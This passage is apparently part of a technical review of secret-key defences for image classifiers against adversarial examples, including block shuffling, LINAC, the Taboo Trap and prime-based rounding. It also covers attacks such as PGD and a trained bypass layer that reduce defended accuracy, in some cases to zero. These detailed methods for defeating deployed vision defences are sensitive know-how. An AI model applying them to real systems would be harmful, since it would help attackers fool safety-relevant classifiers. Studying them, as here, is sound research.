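2. Split the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture at random into 32 batches of 32, and adjust the weights after each batch to lower the error. Ten passes over the picture, each in a new random order, make 320 adjustments.
3. Feed each pixel's position through the trained network and record the 256 activations (the outputs of the units) in the middle hidden layer.
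4. Arrange these numbers in a grid of 32 by 32 positions with 256 channels, where the original had three, and pass the grid to the classifier.

The key sets the starting weights and the pixel order, and both are the same for every picture, which lets a classifier learn from the encodings. Two small networks with different starting weights can store the same photograph in entirely different hidden units, which would leave a classifier no common code to learn. When every network starts from the same weights, a given hidden unit probably plays a similar role from one picture to the next.

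The encoding must also lose information for the defence to work. The small network's layer sizes give it about 270,000 weights to store 3,072 colour values, so with enough training it can copy the picture almost perfectly. Rusu and colleagues tried this by training for 100 passes and using the output layer as the encoding instead of the middle layer. Clean accuracy rose to 96.91%, but the defence offered no robustness, because an attacker could treat the encoding as if it left the picture unchanged.

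They chose the settings by clean accuracy, aiming to match the 93% of the best adversarially trained classifiers. The classifier reached 50.32% with activations from the first hidden layer and 86.92% with those from the second. The middle layer was the earliest to reach the target, at 93.08%, and the two layers after it gave 95.07% and 95.49%. The number of passes involved a similar compromise between speed and accuracy. Five passes gave 85.74%, ten gave 93.08% and 50 gave 95.87%. Accuracy fell from 95.21% when the small network had three hidden layers to 90.41% when it had eight.

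Encoding one picture with LINAC takes about as much computation as running the classifier, itself a very large network, so the defence roughly doubles the computation needed for training and use. Block-wise shuffling needs far less because it only rearranges pixel values. LINAC's computation also grows with the number of pixels. A 224 by 224 photograph, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 49 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 picture, and Rusu and colleagues left larger images to future work.

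### A hundred thousand wrong keys

Rusu and colleagues tested whether a wrong key would do nearly as well as the right one. They drew 100,000 random keys, encoded 100 test images with each and ran the defended classifier on the results. Accuracy averaged about 30% with wrong keys, and the best wrong key reached 57%, compared with over 93% for the right key.

A wrong key therefore works poorly, but it still gives higher accuracy than the 10% expected from guessing among ten classes. Encodings made with different keys evidently have something in common, probably because the small network's design and the way it receives pixel positions don't depend on the key.

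The 57% may be inflated by chance, because each key was tested on only 100 images. If every wrong key had a true accuracy of 30%, the best of 100,000 would still score around 50%. Chance probably explains much, though perhaps not all, of the gap between the average and the best key.

The test covered only about one in 180 trillion possible keys, so it had almost no chance of finding the right one, but it does suggest that good substitutes are uncommon. The step-by-step search that AprilPyone and Kiya tried on their own keys doesn't help against LINAC either. Changing one bit of a generator's seed changes all the starting weights, so an attacker can't build on a nearly correct key. Each guess is also slow to test because the attacker has to train 100 small networks.

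An attacker doesn't have to look for the seed. They could try to estimate the starting weights directly, or use a different function that might work as well for the classifier. Rusu and colleagues built an attack of the second kind, which reduced robust accuracy to about 35%. They also conclude from the key test that an attacker can't get the defended model's outputs on chosen inputs. This is true for an attacker who has only the weights, but not for one who can run the device.

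The strength of a key also depends on how the designer generates it. Rusu and colleagues printed their key and explained its origin so that others could check their results. It is the first 64-bit integer that NumPy, a Python library, generates from the seed 42. This is harmless in research, but a product with a key generated this way would be insecure, because programmers use 42 as an example seed so often that an attacker would try it among the first few guesses.

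### The Taboo Trap puts the key in an alarm

A key can also help to detect adversarial examples without helping to classify them. In *The Taboo Trap*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2019) leave the input untouched and train the network to keep its activations inside secret limits, then raise an alarm when a picture breaks one. They start from an already trained network and record the largest activation that each training picture produces in each layer. From these they set a limit α for every layer, at a chosen percentile. They then continue training with an added penalty for every activation that reaches its layer's limit:

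$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of activations at or above their limit})$$

where L_class is the usual loss for wrong labels and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In use, the device compares every activation with its limit. The comparisons need no extra multiplications, whereas two rival detectors added between 20% and 3,622% to the arithmetic of a small digit classifier. The designers had cheap, battery-powered devices in mind.

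The key is the choice of limits, which can apply to every layer or only some and can forbid a single range or several separate ones. Shumailov and colleagues trained a digit classifier with three keys: a limit for each layer as above, a single range between 0 and 1 on the first layer only, and three separate allowed ranges on all layers. In that order, the keys caught 94%, 97% and 98% of adversarial pictures from a one-step gradient attack, and 94%, 92% and 61% from PGD. They caught 1%, 12% and 6% from DeepFool, which takes small steps until the picture just crosses into another class.

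On CIFAR-10 the alarm works mainly against large changes. With an 18-layer network and false alarms on fewer than 1% of clean pictures, it caught 91% of the successful one-step attacks at a budget of 0.08, but 16% at 0.04 and 1% at 0.02. If colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the standard budget of 8/255 is 0.031, so the alarm would miss most of the successful attacks at that size. Shumailov and colleagues write that iterative attacks can break the defence, and that its purpose is to stop attacks that need little computation from being used at scale.

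An attacker who has the weights can also estimate the limits without the key. Training pushes activations on ordinary images below the limits, and fewer than 1% of these images trigger the alarm. The attacker can therefore run clean images through the network and record the largest activation in each layer, much as the designers did. These values should lie at or just under the limits, so the attacker can add a penalty for exceeding them to PGD.

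Shumailov and colleagues propose that a manufacturer could sell one version to the mass market and another, with different limits, to industry. Adversarial examples built for the first would supposedly fail on the second. Their experiments test each set of limits against general attacks, but not against examples built for another set. A follow-up system, Sitatapatra, addresses this problem directly.

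### Secret rounding to prime numbers

The detector in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, a paper by Fujitsu researchers, uses a longer key, with one secret bit for every colour value, or 3,072 bits for a CIFAR-10 picture. It multiplies each value x, between 0 and 1, by 10ᵏ and drops the fraction to get a whole number n. It then replaces n with the nearest prime below if the secret bit is 0, or the nearest prime above if the bit is 1, and divides by 10ᵏ. With k = 2, a value of 0.38 gives n = 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41.

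The classifier works on the original picture, not the rounded one, and the detector compares the picture's nearest neighbours in two collections of reference images. One collection holds the classifier's internal features, where pictures of the same class lie close together. The other holds the rounded pictures, where the nearest neighbours belong to a mixture of classes. An adversarial example moves to the wrong class in the features but hardly moves among the rounded pictures. The detector measures this mismatch with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the distances inside one group of points with the distances inside another, so the two groups don't need to lie in the same space. It computes three numbers for the nearest neighbours and the same three for a fixed set of cluster centres. Two are Gromov–Wasserstein distances, one for the positions of the points and one for their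 class labels. The third is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the mix of class labels differs between the two collections. A simple trained classifier uses the six numbers to decide whether the picture is adversarial.

On CIFAR-10, the decision was correct for 97.8% of images under PGD and 97.0% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. Accuracy was lowest for blurring, at 85.7%.

It is unclear how much the secret bits contribute. The paper proves that, whatever the secret bit is, a change small enough for the rounding to absorb disappears, and a change that carries a value past a prime alters the result. The bits therefore decide only the direction of rounding. With k = 4, an example setting in the paper, a colour value of 128 becomes about 127.8 or 128.0 on the 0 to 255 scale. No gap between primes below 10,000 exceeds 36, so no value moves by as much as one grey level. Larger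 k makes the movement smaller, and detection accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.7% as k went from 3 to 8.

By this arithmetic, the rounded picture is almost identical to the original. The paper says that the rounding scatters pictures uniformly, which is hard to reconcile with its own definition. The detector may in effect be comparing a picture's neighbours in the classifier's features with its neighbours in plain pixels, and an attacker can compute both without a secret. One experiment is evidence against this explanation, because detection accuracy fell from 94% to about 62% when the researchers replaced prime rounding with uniform, logarithmic or Fibonacci-based rounding. But they didn't include unrounded pictures in the comparison, so it doesn't settle what the secret adds.

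The researchers also tested attackers who know everything but the secret bits. They call these attacks white-box, though grey-box is the usual term. The attacker's guessed distribution p(b) for the bits b mixes fair and biased coins, and the attacker looks for a picture x near the original x₀ that maximises

$$\ell(f(x), y) - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{b \sim p(b)}\left[C(x, x_0; b)\right]$$

The first term is the classifier's loss on the true label y. The second is a penalty C for moving away from x₀ in the classifier's features and in the rounded images, averaged over many guesses of b, and λ balances the two. One version of the attack doubles the weight on the classifier's features. On CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale images, the detector's error rate rose from about 2% under ordinary attacks to between 10% and 16% under these.

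A stronger attack could lower accuracy further. The current attack tries to keep the image's original features while changing its label, and these aims conflict because the label depends on the features. Its penalty also doesn't include the detector's output. An attacker could instead build a copy of the whole detector with guessed bits and optimise directly against the copy's output. If the bits matter as little as the arithmetic suggests, the copy would behave almost exactly like the real detector.

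The design makes a leaked key easy to replace. The classifier doesn't depend on the bits, so the owner can draw new ones without retraining it, and only needs to round the reference pictures again and perhaps refit the final step. Speed is a bigger obstacle on a device, because the detector takes 0.12 seconds per picture and a camera recording 30 frames a second leaves 0.033 seconds for each.

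## What did the designers' own tests show, and which attacker did they assume?

AprilPyone and Kiya ran six general-purpose attacks on their classifiers and six more that took the key into account. Their best result came from FFX encryption with 4 by 4 blocks. On CIFAR-10, this classifier labelled 92.30% of unmodified test images correctly, and 91.48% after a PGD attack at 8/255. An adversarially trained network scored 83.80% and 46.44%. On ImageNet, the FFX classifier scored 72.18% clean and 71.43% under attack, close to the 73.70% clean accuracy of an undefended network. Adversarial training still gives lower accuracy under attack. The most robust model in Bunzel's 2026 collection keeps 75.28% on CIFAR-10.

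### The attacker ran the wrong function

PGD needs a function to differentiate. AprilPyone and Kiya gave their attacker the trained weights and the algorithm, but not K. The attacker therefore picked a key K′ at random, put the transformation with that key in front of the stolen network, and took 50 steps of 2/255 to raise the loss

$$L\big(f(t(x', K')),\, y\big)$$

The designers then scrambled the finished image x′ with the real key K and checked the label from f(t(x′, K)). The attacker had increased the loss of a different function from the one the designers tested.

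The adversarially trained network has no key, so PGD attacked the same function that the test measured, and its 46.44% accuracy is against an attacker who knows everything about it. The keyed classifier's 91.48% is against an attacker who lacks the key, which is part of the classifier. In the 2021 journal version, AprilPyone and Kiya report that attacks with the correct key were 100% successful, which leaves their classifier with 0% accuracy against an attacker who has the key, compared with 46.44% for the adversarially trained network.

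The wrong-key attack seems to have worked partly as random noise. PGD fooled the FFX classifier on 1.96% of a sample of 1,000 images that the classifier had labelled correctly. At that rate, accuracy on the whole test set should have fallen from 92.30% to about 90.5%, but it fell only to 91.48%. Sampling error may explain some of the difference. The rest probably comes from images that the classifier got wrong before the attack and right after it, a change that a well-aimed attack would rarely cause.

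The designers' first paper tested only shuffling, with a budget as large as 32/255. The classifier with 4 by 4 blocks kept 84.72% accuracy after 20 steps of PGD from the original picture, but only 66.45% when the attack started from a random point within the budget. The random start adds noise of up to 32 grey levels to every colour value before the first step, and that noise alone seems to have caused much of the loss in accuracy.

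### Larger blocks cost accuracy and broke bit flipping

The designers chose 4 by 4 blocks after testing four block sizes. The table gives clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and the success rate of the wrong-key PGD attack at 8/255.

| Block size M | Shuffling, clean | Shuffling, attack success | Bit flipping, clean | Bit flipping, attack success | FFX, clean | FFX, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
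| 2 | 94.45% | 9.80% | 95.32% | 9.62% | 93.67% | 1.77% |
| 4 | 91.84% | 3.30% | 93.41% | 4.64% | 92.30% | 1.96% |
| 8 | 85.12% | 4.00% | 91.54% | 84.34% | 91.99% | 1.41% |
| 16 | 76.22% | 3.42% | 92.68% | 98.98% | 91.38% | 1.60% |

With shuffling, increasing the block size M from 2 to 4 lowers accuracy by 2.6 points and cuts the attack's success to a third. Larger blocks lower accuracy far more and add no protection. Block size has almost no effect on FFX.

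Bit flipping fails completely at M = 8 and M = 16, even against an attacker who uses a random key, although the number of possible keys grows enormously with block size. The designers report the failure without explaining it. A likely cause is that a small filter sliding over a 16 by 16 block is applied to 256 different local patterns of flipped and unflipped values, so the network probably learns features that work whichever values are flipped. Such a network would also work on pictures flipped with a wrong key, and its gradients would be useful to an attacker who has only a wrong key.

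Against bit flipping at M = 16, PGD succeeded on 98.98% of images, but Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on only 5.40% and EAD, a related attack that keeps the sum of all changes small, on 8.75%. These last two attacks look for the smallest change that works, and such changes transfer badly even when the defence is this weak. Their near-zero success rates against every classifier with M = 4 are therefore weak evidence that the defence works.

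### Attacks that took the key into account

AprilPyone and Kiya accepted that general attacks were not enough and designed others for an attacker who knows how the defence works. They ran them all on CIFAR-10 with M = 4, and the table shows how often each attack succeeded.

| Attack | Shuffling | Bit flipping | FFX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random keys, tested on one image | 3.80% | 3.50% | 1.70% |
| Random keys, tested on a batch | 4.45% | 3.82% | 1.23% |
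| Swap-by-swap search | 3.70% | 77.76% | 3.27% |
| PGD on the scrambled image, then unscrambling | 3.87% | 78.22% | no valid examples |
| PGD averaged over 30 keys | 1.70% | 1.58% | 5.24% |
| Surrogate model with another key | 5.07% | 1.49% | 6.41% |

In the single-image search, the attacker tries up to 20,000 random keys on one picture and stops as soon as the network gives the right label. This is a very weak test of a key, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and even a useless key gives the right label about one time in ten. On average, the search would stop after about ten tries, with a key no better than any other. The results fit this, as they are about the same as those of PGD with an unselected random key. Testing each key on a batch of pictures is sounder, but at M = 4 no feasible number of random guesses comes near the right permutation.

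The swap-by-swap search improves a single guess at the vector by keeping every swap that raises accuracy on a batch of 128 images. PGD with the resulting vector succeeded on 77.76% of images when the defence used bit flipping.

The search starts closer to the true key with bit flipping than with a permutation. A random guess with half its entries set to 1 agrees with the true vector at about 24 of 48 positions, and about 12 well-chosen swaps correct the rest. A random permutation agrees with the true one at a single position on average, and correcting it takes about 44 swaps. Accuracy on a batch of 128 pictures moves only in steps of 0.78 percentage points, and one good swap at the start may change no label, so the search can't detect that the swap helped.

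An attacker who has the weights could have compared guesses by their loss, which can reveal a slightly better guess that accuracy misses because no label changes. AprilPyone and Kiya's search did not use the loss, so their result for shuffling shows that this particular search fails but leaves open whether a better one would succeed.

The designers also play down the bit-flipping result, pointing out that the attack needs the weights and that a recovered key works for only one model. But they assume that the attacker may have stolen the weights.

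The next attack in the table runs PGD on the scrambled picture and unscrambles the result with the key from the swap search. Its success was limited by the quality of that key. With FFX, small changes to the scrambled picture can become large when it is unscrambled, so the resulting pictures were visibly distorted.

The idea of averaging over keys comes from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, in which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used it against a defence that randomly resizes and pads every picture. The defence's designers had dismissed an attack on all the random patterns as "computationally impossible". Averaging the gradient over many random patterns reduced accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0%. This works because the defence draws a new pattern each time, so a change that succeeds on average succeeds in practice. A keyed classifier uses the same key for every picture, so averaging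 over 30 other keys produces a change that suits those keys but not necessarily the real one. Against shuffling and bit flipping, the averaged attack did worse than PGD with a single random key.

In the last attack in the table, the attacker trains a complete surrogate model with their own key and transfers adversarial examples from it. This was the strongest of the six attacks against shuffling and FFX, but it succeeded on only 5.07% and 6.41% of images, respectively.

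### Whose key did the queries carry?

AprilPyone and Kiya's general attacks include three that need only the classifier's outputs. OnePixel changes a few pixels (ten in these tests). SPSA estimates the gradient from the scores of slightly altered copies of the image, and NATTACK learns a probability distribution from which it can draw adversarial examples. Against shuffling with M = 4, they succeeded on 5.00%, 3.00% and 0.20% of images, respectively. These rates are surprisingly low, because the classifier applies the key itself and so hiding the key should not affect these attacks.

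These three figures follow from the threat model. The designers' black-box attacker "queries the protected model with their key", meaning the attacker's own key, K′. The answers therefore come from f(t(x, K′)), the same wrong function that PGD attacked. Any attack made on one function and tested on another is a transfer attack, so the figures don't show how well the classifier would resist an attacker who can use it normally.

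The designers measured that a few weeks later in *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020). They attacked a shuffling classifier with M = 4 and the same clean accuracy, 91.84%, but this time every query was scrambled with the correct key.

| Attack on shuffling, M = 4 | Success, attacker's own key | Success, correct key |
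|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 3.00% | 99.71% |
| NATTACK | 0.20% | 99.90% |
| Square | not tested | 98.86% |

SPSA used the same settings in both tests, while NATTACK ran for 500 iterations in the earlier test and 100 in the later one. The Square attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, used 2,000 queries per image. All three attacks also defeated the whole-image shuffling of Taran and colleagues, with success rates between 98.80% and 99.70%. The attackers did not learn the key in any of these tests.

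Whether an attacker gets such answers depends on where the key is, and AprilPyone and Kiya describe two arrangements. In the first, the provider stores the key and applies it to every picture, as in a self-driving car. In the second, the user must send the key with each picture, as with an online image-recognition service. They add in the journal version that query attacks are possible in the first arrangement, because the attacker gets correct output, so their tests concentrate on the second.

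So the designers' main tests leave out the car, which is their own example. The second arrangement fits the tests better. An attacker without the key could post a doctored picture, and a customer's program could then send it to the service with the right key. But every customer's program has to contain the key, so a leak from any one of them would expose it.

Carlini and colleagues hold that attacks on a defence should stay within the threat model its designers state. An attack that succeeds outside that model can show that the defence has limited practical use, but they don't count it as a break. By this standard, the 99% success rates do not refute AprilPyone and Kiya's claim, which assumed an attacker who never sees the output under the correct key, though they do show that the same classifier would not protect a car whose owner can show the classifier pictures and read its scores.

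Four kinds of attacker matter for a device, and the designers' tests deal adequately with only one of them, the attacker who has the weights but not the key. The threat model excludes an attacker who can run the device. It also excludes one who can read its memory, because the designers require the key to be stored securely. For an attacker who holds one device and targets another, the only evidence is the surrogate test, which used one surrogate for each transformation and only general-purpose transfer methods.

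### A vote among nine classifiers

AprilPyone and Kiya defended against query attacks with nine shuffling classifiers, each with its own key, and took the majority vote as the label. The user sees the class probabilities of only one classifier, which uses blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, while the other eight use 2 by 2 blocks. The system reached 95.56% clean accuracy, compared with 95.45% for an undefended network. SPSA succeeded on 8.90% of images, NATTACK on 1.73% and Square on 0.82%.

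In this design too, the attacker sees a different function from the one that determines the final label. The three attacks use probabilities from a single classifier, which has one of the nine votes. When all nine classifiers used 2 by 2 blocks, so that the visible one resembled the rest, SPSA's success rate rose to 58.33%. The protection therefore seems to come largely from showing the attacker an unrepresentative classifier. An attacker who can also see the final label can ignore the probabilities and search for the boundary where the vote changes. AprilPyone and Kiya did not test such an attack.

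### The record of other defences

Designers' tests of their own defences have often proved unreliable in this field. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a leading 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which give an attacker no useful gradient even though adversarial examples still exist. Their attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly. The two defences that held up both used adversarial training.

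One of their warning signs is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one. An attacker with more knowledge should never do worse, so the white-box attack can't be working properly. This happens several times in AprilPyone and Kiya's results. Against FFX with M = 16, white-box PGD succeeded on 1.60% of images, while the black-box attacks SPSA and NATTACK succeeded on 6.62% and 6.30%. The cause is also clearest for FFX, because a lookup table has no gradient for PGD to use. Some of FFX's apparent advantage over shuffling may therefore come from PGD not working properly.

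In the journal version, AprilPyone and Kiya accept that their defence obfuscates gradients, and call it "hard-obfuscating" because the attacker must first guess the key. Anyone who has the key can compute the exact gradient for shuffling and bit flipping, but an attacker without it lacks a component of the classifier. This is only partly the same problem as in the 2018 study, where the attackers had every component and needed a better way to differentiate the classifier. Their success against those seven defences therefore doesn't prove that keyed shuffling must fail too.

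The study by Tramèr and colleagues is a closer comparison because it examines the quality of designers' tests. They estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They still circumvented all thirteen defences they selected, using only known techniques. A common fault, in their view, was reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. None of the thirteen relied on a secret key, and their designers claimed that all of them resisted an attacker who knows everything. The study therefore does not predict how well a keyed classifier will resist an attacker who lacks the key.

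The fault they describe is still visible in AprilPyone and Kiya's tests. Averaging over keys was meant for defences with fresh randomness, and it achieved almost nothing. The designers built only one attack, the swap-by-swap search, around the structure of their own key. It broke one of the three transformations, and they did not develop it further for the other two. Rusu and colleagues later attacked block-wise shuffling by training a replacement for the secret step instead of searching for the key.

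## Can an attacker who has the weights get round the key without learning it?

An attacker who has the weights can get round block-wise pixel shuffling without learning the key. Rusu and colleagues trained a shuffling classifier that labelled 96.98% of unmodified CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They then attacked it with their Parametric Bypass Approximation (PBA), which trains a substitute for the secret step. The attack used the weights and the training images but not the key, and it reduced accuracy to 0.00% at a budget of 8/255. LINAC, their own defence, kept 35.32% accuracy under PBA.

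### Why the usual attacks need the secret step

Two older techniques break most defences that process the input, but both require the attacker to run that processing. Against a keyed classifier, the attacker needs the key both to scramble the image and to map the resulting changes back to the original pixels.

Some defences transform the input in ways that destroy the gradient. Rounding, for example, has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so PGD makes no progress. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner solved this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker uses the real transformation on the forward pass, which computes the network's output, and a smooth approximation on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. If the transformation hardly changes the image, the approximation can be the identity.

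*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) used the same technique to break a defence called Sabre, which rounded its inputs to one of eight levels and so made the gradient exactly zero. The paper commented out the responsible line of code during the attack and restored it for the final test.

When a transformation changes the picture a lot, as shuffling does, the attacker can train a model to approximate it. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) describes the usual method, which is to make the model's output as close as possible to the transformation's. This training requires many pictures paired with their transformed versions, which an attacker without K can't produce.

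The other technique, expectation over transformation (EOT), comes from *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017). Its purpose there was to make adversarial examples that survive changes of viewpoint. At every step the attacker samples several transformations from a distribution T, differentiates through each and averages the results:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, f(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\, \nabla_x f(t(x))$$

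Averaging over sampled keys fails against a keyed classifier, as AprilPyone and Kiya found when they tried it with 30 keys. The classifier always uses the same permutation, and a sample will practically never contain it because there are about 10⁶¹ possible permutations.

An attacker without the key could replace the transformation on both the forward and backward passes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner tried this on defences without keys and found it completely ineffective in one case and many times less effective than BPDA in another. PBA also does this, but uses a different method to choose the replacement.

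### Training a substitute through the stolen weights

The attacker has the defended network f with its trained weights θ̂, knows the loss it was trained on, and has labelled images. The attack has four steps:

1. Put a small trainable function h in front of f. It takes a plain image and returns an array of the shape that f expects.
2. Train h on the labelled images to lower the ordinary classification loss, leaving the weights of f unchanged.
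3. Run PGD or any other attack on the combined network f(h(x)), the bypass classifier, which has no secret parts.
4. Show the resulting images to the real classifier, f(t(x, K)).

Step 2 solves the problem

$$\psi^* = \arg\min_{\psi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x, y \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(f_{\hat\theta}(h_\psi(x)),\, y\big)\right]$$

where ψ stands for the parameters of h, 𝒟 is the training set and ℒ_CE is the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of wrong labels. The formula contains neither t nor K. The attacker never sees a scrambled picture, and the labels take the place of the missing examples. The network learned to recognise pictures scrambled in one particular way, so an h that makes it label plain pictures correctly must supply something that the network can use in their place.

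The attack obtains a function that works in place of the key. It doesn't extract the key itself from the model, which AprilPyone and Kiya had ruled out.

Rusu and colleagues used very simple functions for h. Against shuffling, they used a single linear layer without biases (added constants), initialised to the identity so that it left pictures unchanged at first. They trained it for 300 passes over the training set and found that a small initial learning rate of 0.001 kept training stable. Against LINAC, they used one convolutional layer with 3 by 3 filters, which turns the three colour channels into LINAC's 256. Its dimensions give it 7,168 trainable parameters, and 100 passes were enough to train it, compared with 1,000 for the defended classifier.

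### Why gradient descent succeeds where swapping failed

AprilPyone and Kiya's swap-by-swap search used the same stolen weights and succeeded on only 3.70% of shuffled images. Rusu and colleagues say their linear layer exploits the block structure, but they don't give its size or explain why such a simple layer is enough. The following explanation is an inference from the algebra.

Shuffling multiplies every block by the same 48 by 48 matrix P, so a linear layer that multiplies every block by a trainable 48 by 48 matrix A can reproduce it exactly. The attacker then has 2,304 numbers to find. Let b_j be the j-th block of a picture and g_j the gradient of the loss with respect to the transformed block Ab_j. A picture has 64 blocks, and the gradient with respect to the matrix is

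$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} = \sum_{j=1}^{64} g_j\, b_j^{\top}$$

The entry in row k and column l of this matrix is the sum of g_j(k) · b_j(l) over the blocks. The update increases A_kl if the loss would fall when output position k became brighter in the blocks where input position l is bright. One backward pass through the network gives the corrections for all 2,304 numbers.

Unlike a permutation, the matrix can also change gradually. The key turns the toy block (52, 60, 200, 210) into (210, 52, 200, 60). A matrix a tenth of the way from the identity to P turns the same block into (67.8, 59.2, 200, 195). That is not a shuffled block, but if it resembles one slightly more than the original does, the loss will probably fall a little, and gradient descent can continue in that direction. The swap search could only make complete swaps, and a helpful swap might not change a single label.

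Using the same permutation for every block also helps the attacker, because the 50,000 training images contain 3.2 million blocks and each is evidence about the same matrix.

This is also why the number of keys is a poor measure of the defence's strength. Going from 4 by 4 to 16 by 16 blocks increases the number of permutations from about 2²⁰³ to about 2⁶²⁵⁹, while the matrix grows from 2,304 entries to 589,824. That is still a small layer compared with the millions of weights in a typical image classifier.

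PBA doesn't need A to be a permutation, and Rusu and colleagues don't report whether theirs came close to one. If it did, the attacker could read the order from the largest entry in each row, shuffle some test pictures accordingly and check that the network labels them correctly. That would recover everything the key determines. The attacker wouldn't learn the seed, but doesn't need it. If a vision transformer's patches coincide with the blocks, the attacker can do without the extra matrix and retrain the patch embedding W on plain pictures, because W(Pb) = (WP)b.

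Rusu and colleagues did not attack bit flipping or FFX. A linear layer with 48 added constants should imitate bit flipping just as easily. A linear layer can't reproduce FFX's lookup table, but an attacker could train a table with one entry for each of the 256 grey levels at each of the 48 positions, 12,288 numbers in all. It is unknown whether gradient descent through the frozen network would find a good table, and PGD would still need a way to handle the table's jumps.

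### Block shuffling falls to zero

Rusu and colleagues built the shuffling defence themselves, with the recommended 4 by 4 blocks. Their clean accuracy was 96.98% (97.03% in their appendix), compared with the designers' 91.84%, because they used a much larger network and a better training procedure.

They first tried transfer attacks that ignore the defence. The table gives the remaining accuracy, counting an image as robust only if it survived every attack computed on a given source. The ℓ2 norm measures the size of a change to an image as the square root of the sum of the squared differences in colour values, which lie between 0 and 1.

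| Attacks computed on | Accuracy left, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Accuracy left, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An undefended network | 60.65% | 90.41% |
| Two adversarially trained networks | 30.61% and 21.17% | 85.29% and 69.00% |
| The bypass classifier (PBA) | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The transfer attacks had already succeeded far more often than PGD did in the designers' own tests, where it fooled the model on 3.30% of images. An attacker who used the stolen weights with a wrong key did worse than one who didn't use them. Still, someone who tested only with transfer attacks would have concluded that the defence offered real protection, especially against ℓ2 changes. With PBA, plain PGD reduced accuracy to 0.00% at 8/255.

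PBA stays within AprilPyone and Kiya's threat model, unlike the query attacks. The attacker has the weights, the algorithm and a public data set, but never sees the key or any output that depends on it. PBA therefore refutes the designers' claim for shuffling, as they stated it.

### LINAC holds up better

Rusu and colleagues attacked their own defence more thoroughly than AprilPyone and Kiya had attacked theirs. They used PGD with 100 steps from ten random starts, a longer version of PGD that pushes the picture towards one wrong class after another, the Square attack with 10,000 evaluations from each of ten starts, and AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. As a check, they ran the same kind of evaluation on four defences without keys, two based on JPEG compression and two on principal component analysis, which discards fine detail. None of the four kept more than 2.26% accuracy at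 8/255.

Without the key, an attacker can't run any of the attacks on LINAC directly and has to compute them on another network. Rusu and colleagues tried transferring attacks from 23 source models, and then tried PBA. The LINAC classifier's accuracy on clean images is 93.08%.

| Attacks computed on | Accuracy left, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Accuracy left, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| An undefended network | 81.91% | 86.06% |
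| A network adversarially trained for ℓ∞ | 54.97% | 79.42% |
| A network adversarially trained for ℓ2 | 39.20% | 71.92% |
| Ten LINAC classifiers with the attacker's keys | 75.64% | 83.48% |
| Ten classifiers on LINAC's reconstructed colours | 51.17% | 71.89% |
| All 23 source models together | 37.04% | 68.41% |
| One bypass classifier (PBA) | 35.32% | 61.23% |

Perturbations made on any one of the ten LINAC classifiers left the target with about 82% accuracy, even though these classifiers shared its algorithm and architecture and used the ten best keys from the earlier guessing test. Perturbations made on an adversarially trained network without LINAC were far more effective. Classifiers with different LINAC keys evidently make mistakes on different perturbations.

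The ten classifiers in the next row were an attempt to use BPDA without the key. In them, LINAC uses the attacker's own keys and passes on reconstructed colours instead of hidden activations. This removes LINAC's protection against BPDA, so the attacker can compute adversarial examples on these classifiers and try them on the real target. Examples from any one classifier reduced the target's accuracy to below 65%, and examples from all ten together reduced it to 51.17%.

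Attacking through a single bypass classifier lowered accuracy more than transferring attacks from all 23 models. It also took less compute, since Rusu and colleagues estimate that the large transfer test needed about a hundred times as much as a standard evaluation.

Accuracy is higher in the ℓ2 column partly because the budget is smaller. Changing every colour value by 8 levels, the ℓ∞ limit, gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. But undefended networks also fail almost completely at the ℓ2 limit, so LINAC appears to hinder ℓ2 attacks more than ℓ∞ attacks, as Rusu and colleagues also conclude.

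Some of the protection may come from LINAC's blurring. When the small network trained for five passes over a picture, the classifier kept 49.01% accuracy on PGD examples from the ℓ2-trained network. This fell to 44.06% with ten passes and 35.90% with 50, although clean accuracy rose. A more faithful encoding preserves more of the picture but also more of the attacker's changes. Under ℓ2 attacks, however, accuracy rose with more passes, from 70.65% to 78.06%.

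### A bypass that works too well

The bypass classifier for LINAC correctly labelled 95.35% of clean test images, two percentage points more than the classifier it was meant to imitate, but its accuracy under PGD was 0%. Rusu and colleagues conclude that the defended network's decision boundaries are not inherently robust, and that LINAC only makes adversarial perturbations harder to find.

The attack defeats the bypass classifier completely, but the same pictures leave the real one with 35.32% accuracy, probably because h doesn't resemble LINAC. The 3 by 3 layer computes each output from nine neighbouring pixels with fixed weights, while LINAC computes a pixel's code through 320 training steps on the whole picture. The high clean accuracy suggests that h learned a different input mapping for the frozen network, one that discards less of the picture than LINAC does. If so, PGD on f(h(x))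 is another transfer attack, though from a model unusually similar to the target. With shuffling, h can match the secret step exactly, so the attack loses almost no strength in transfer.

Rusu and colleagues give a similar explanation. They plotted the decision boundaries of several models around five test pictures. The bypass classifier's boundaries were much smoother than LINAC's, and were sometimes closer to the picture and sometimes farther away.

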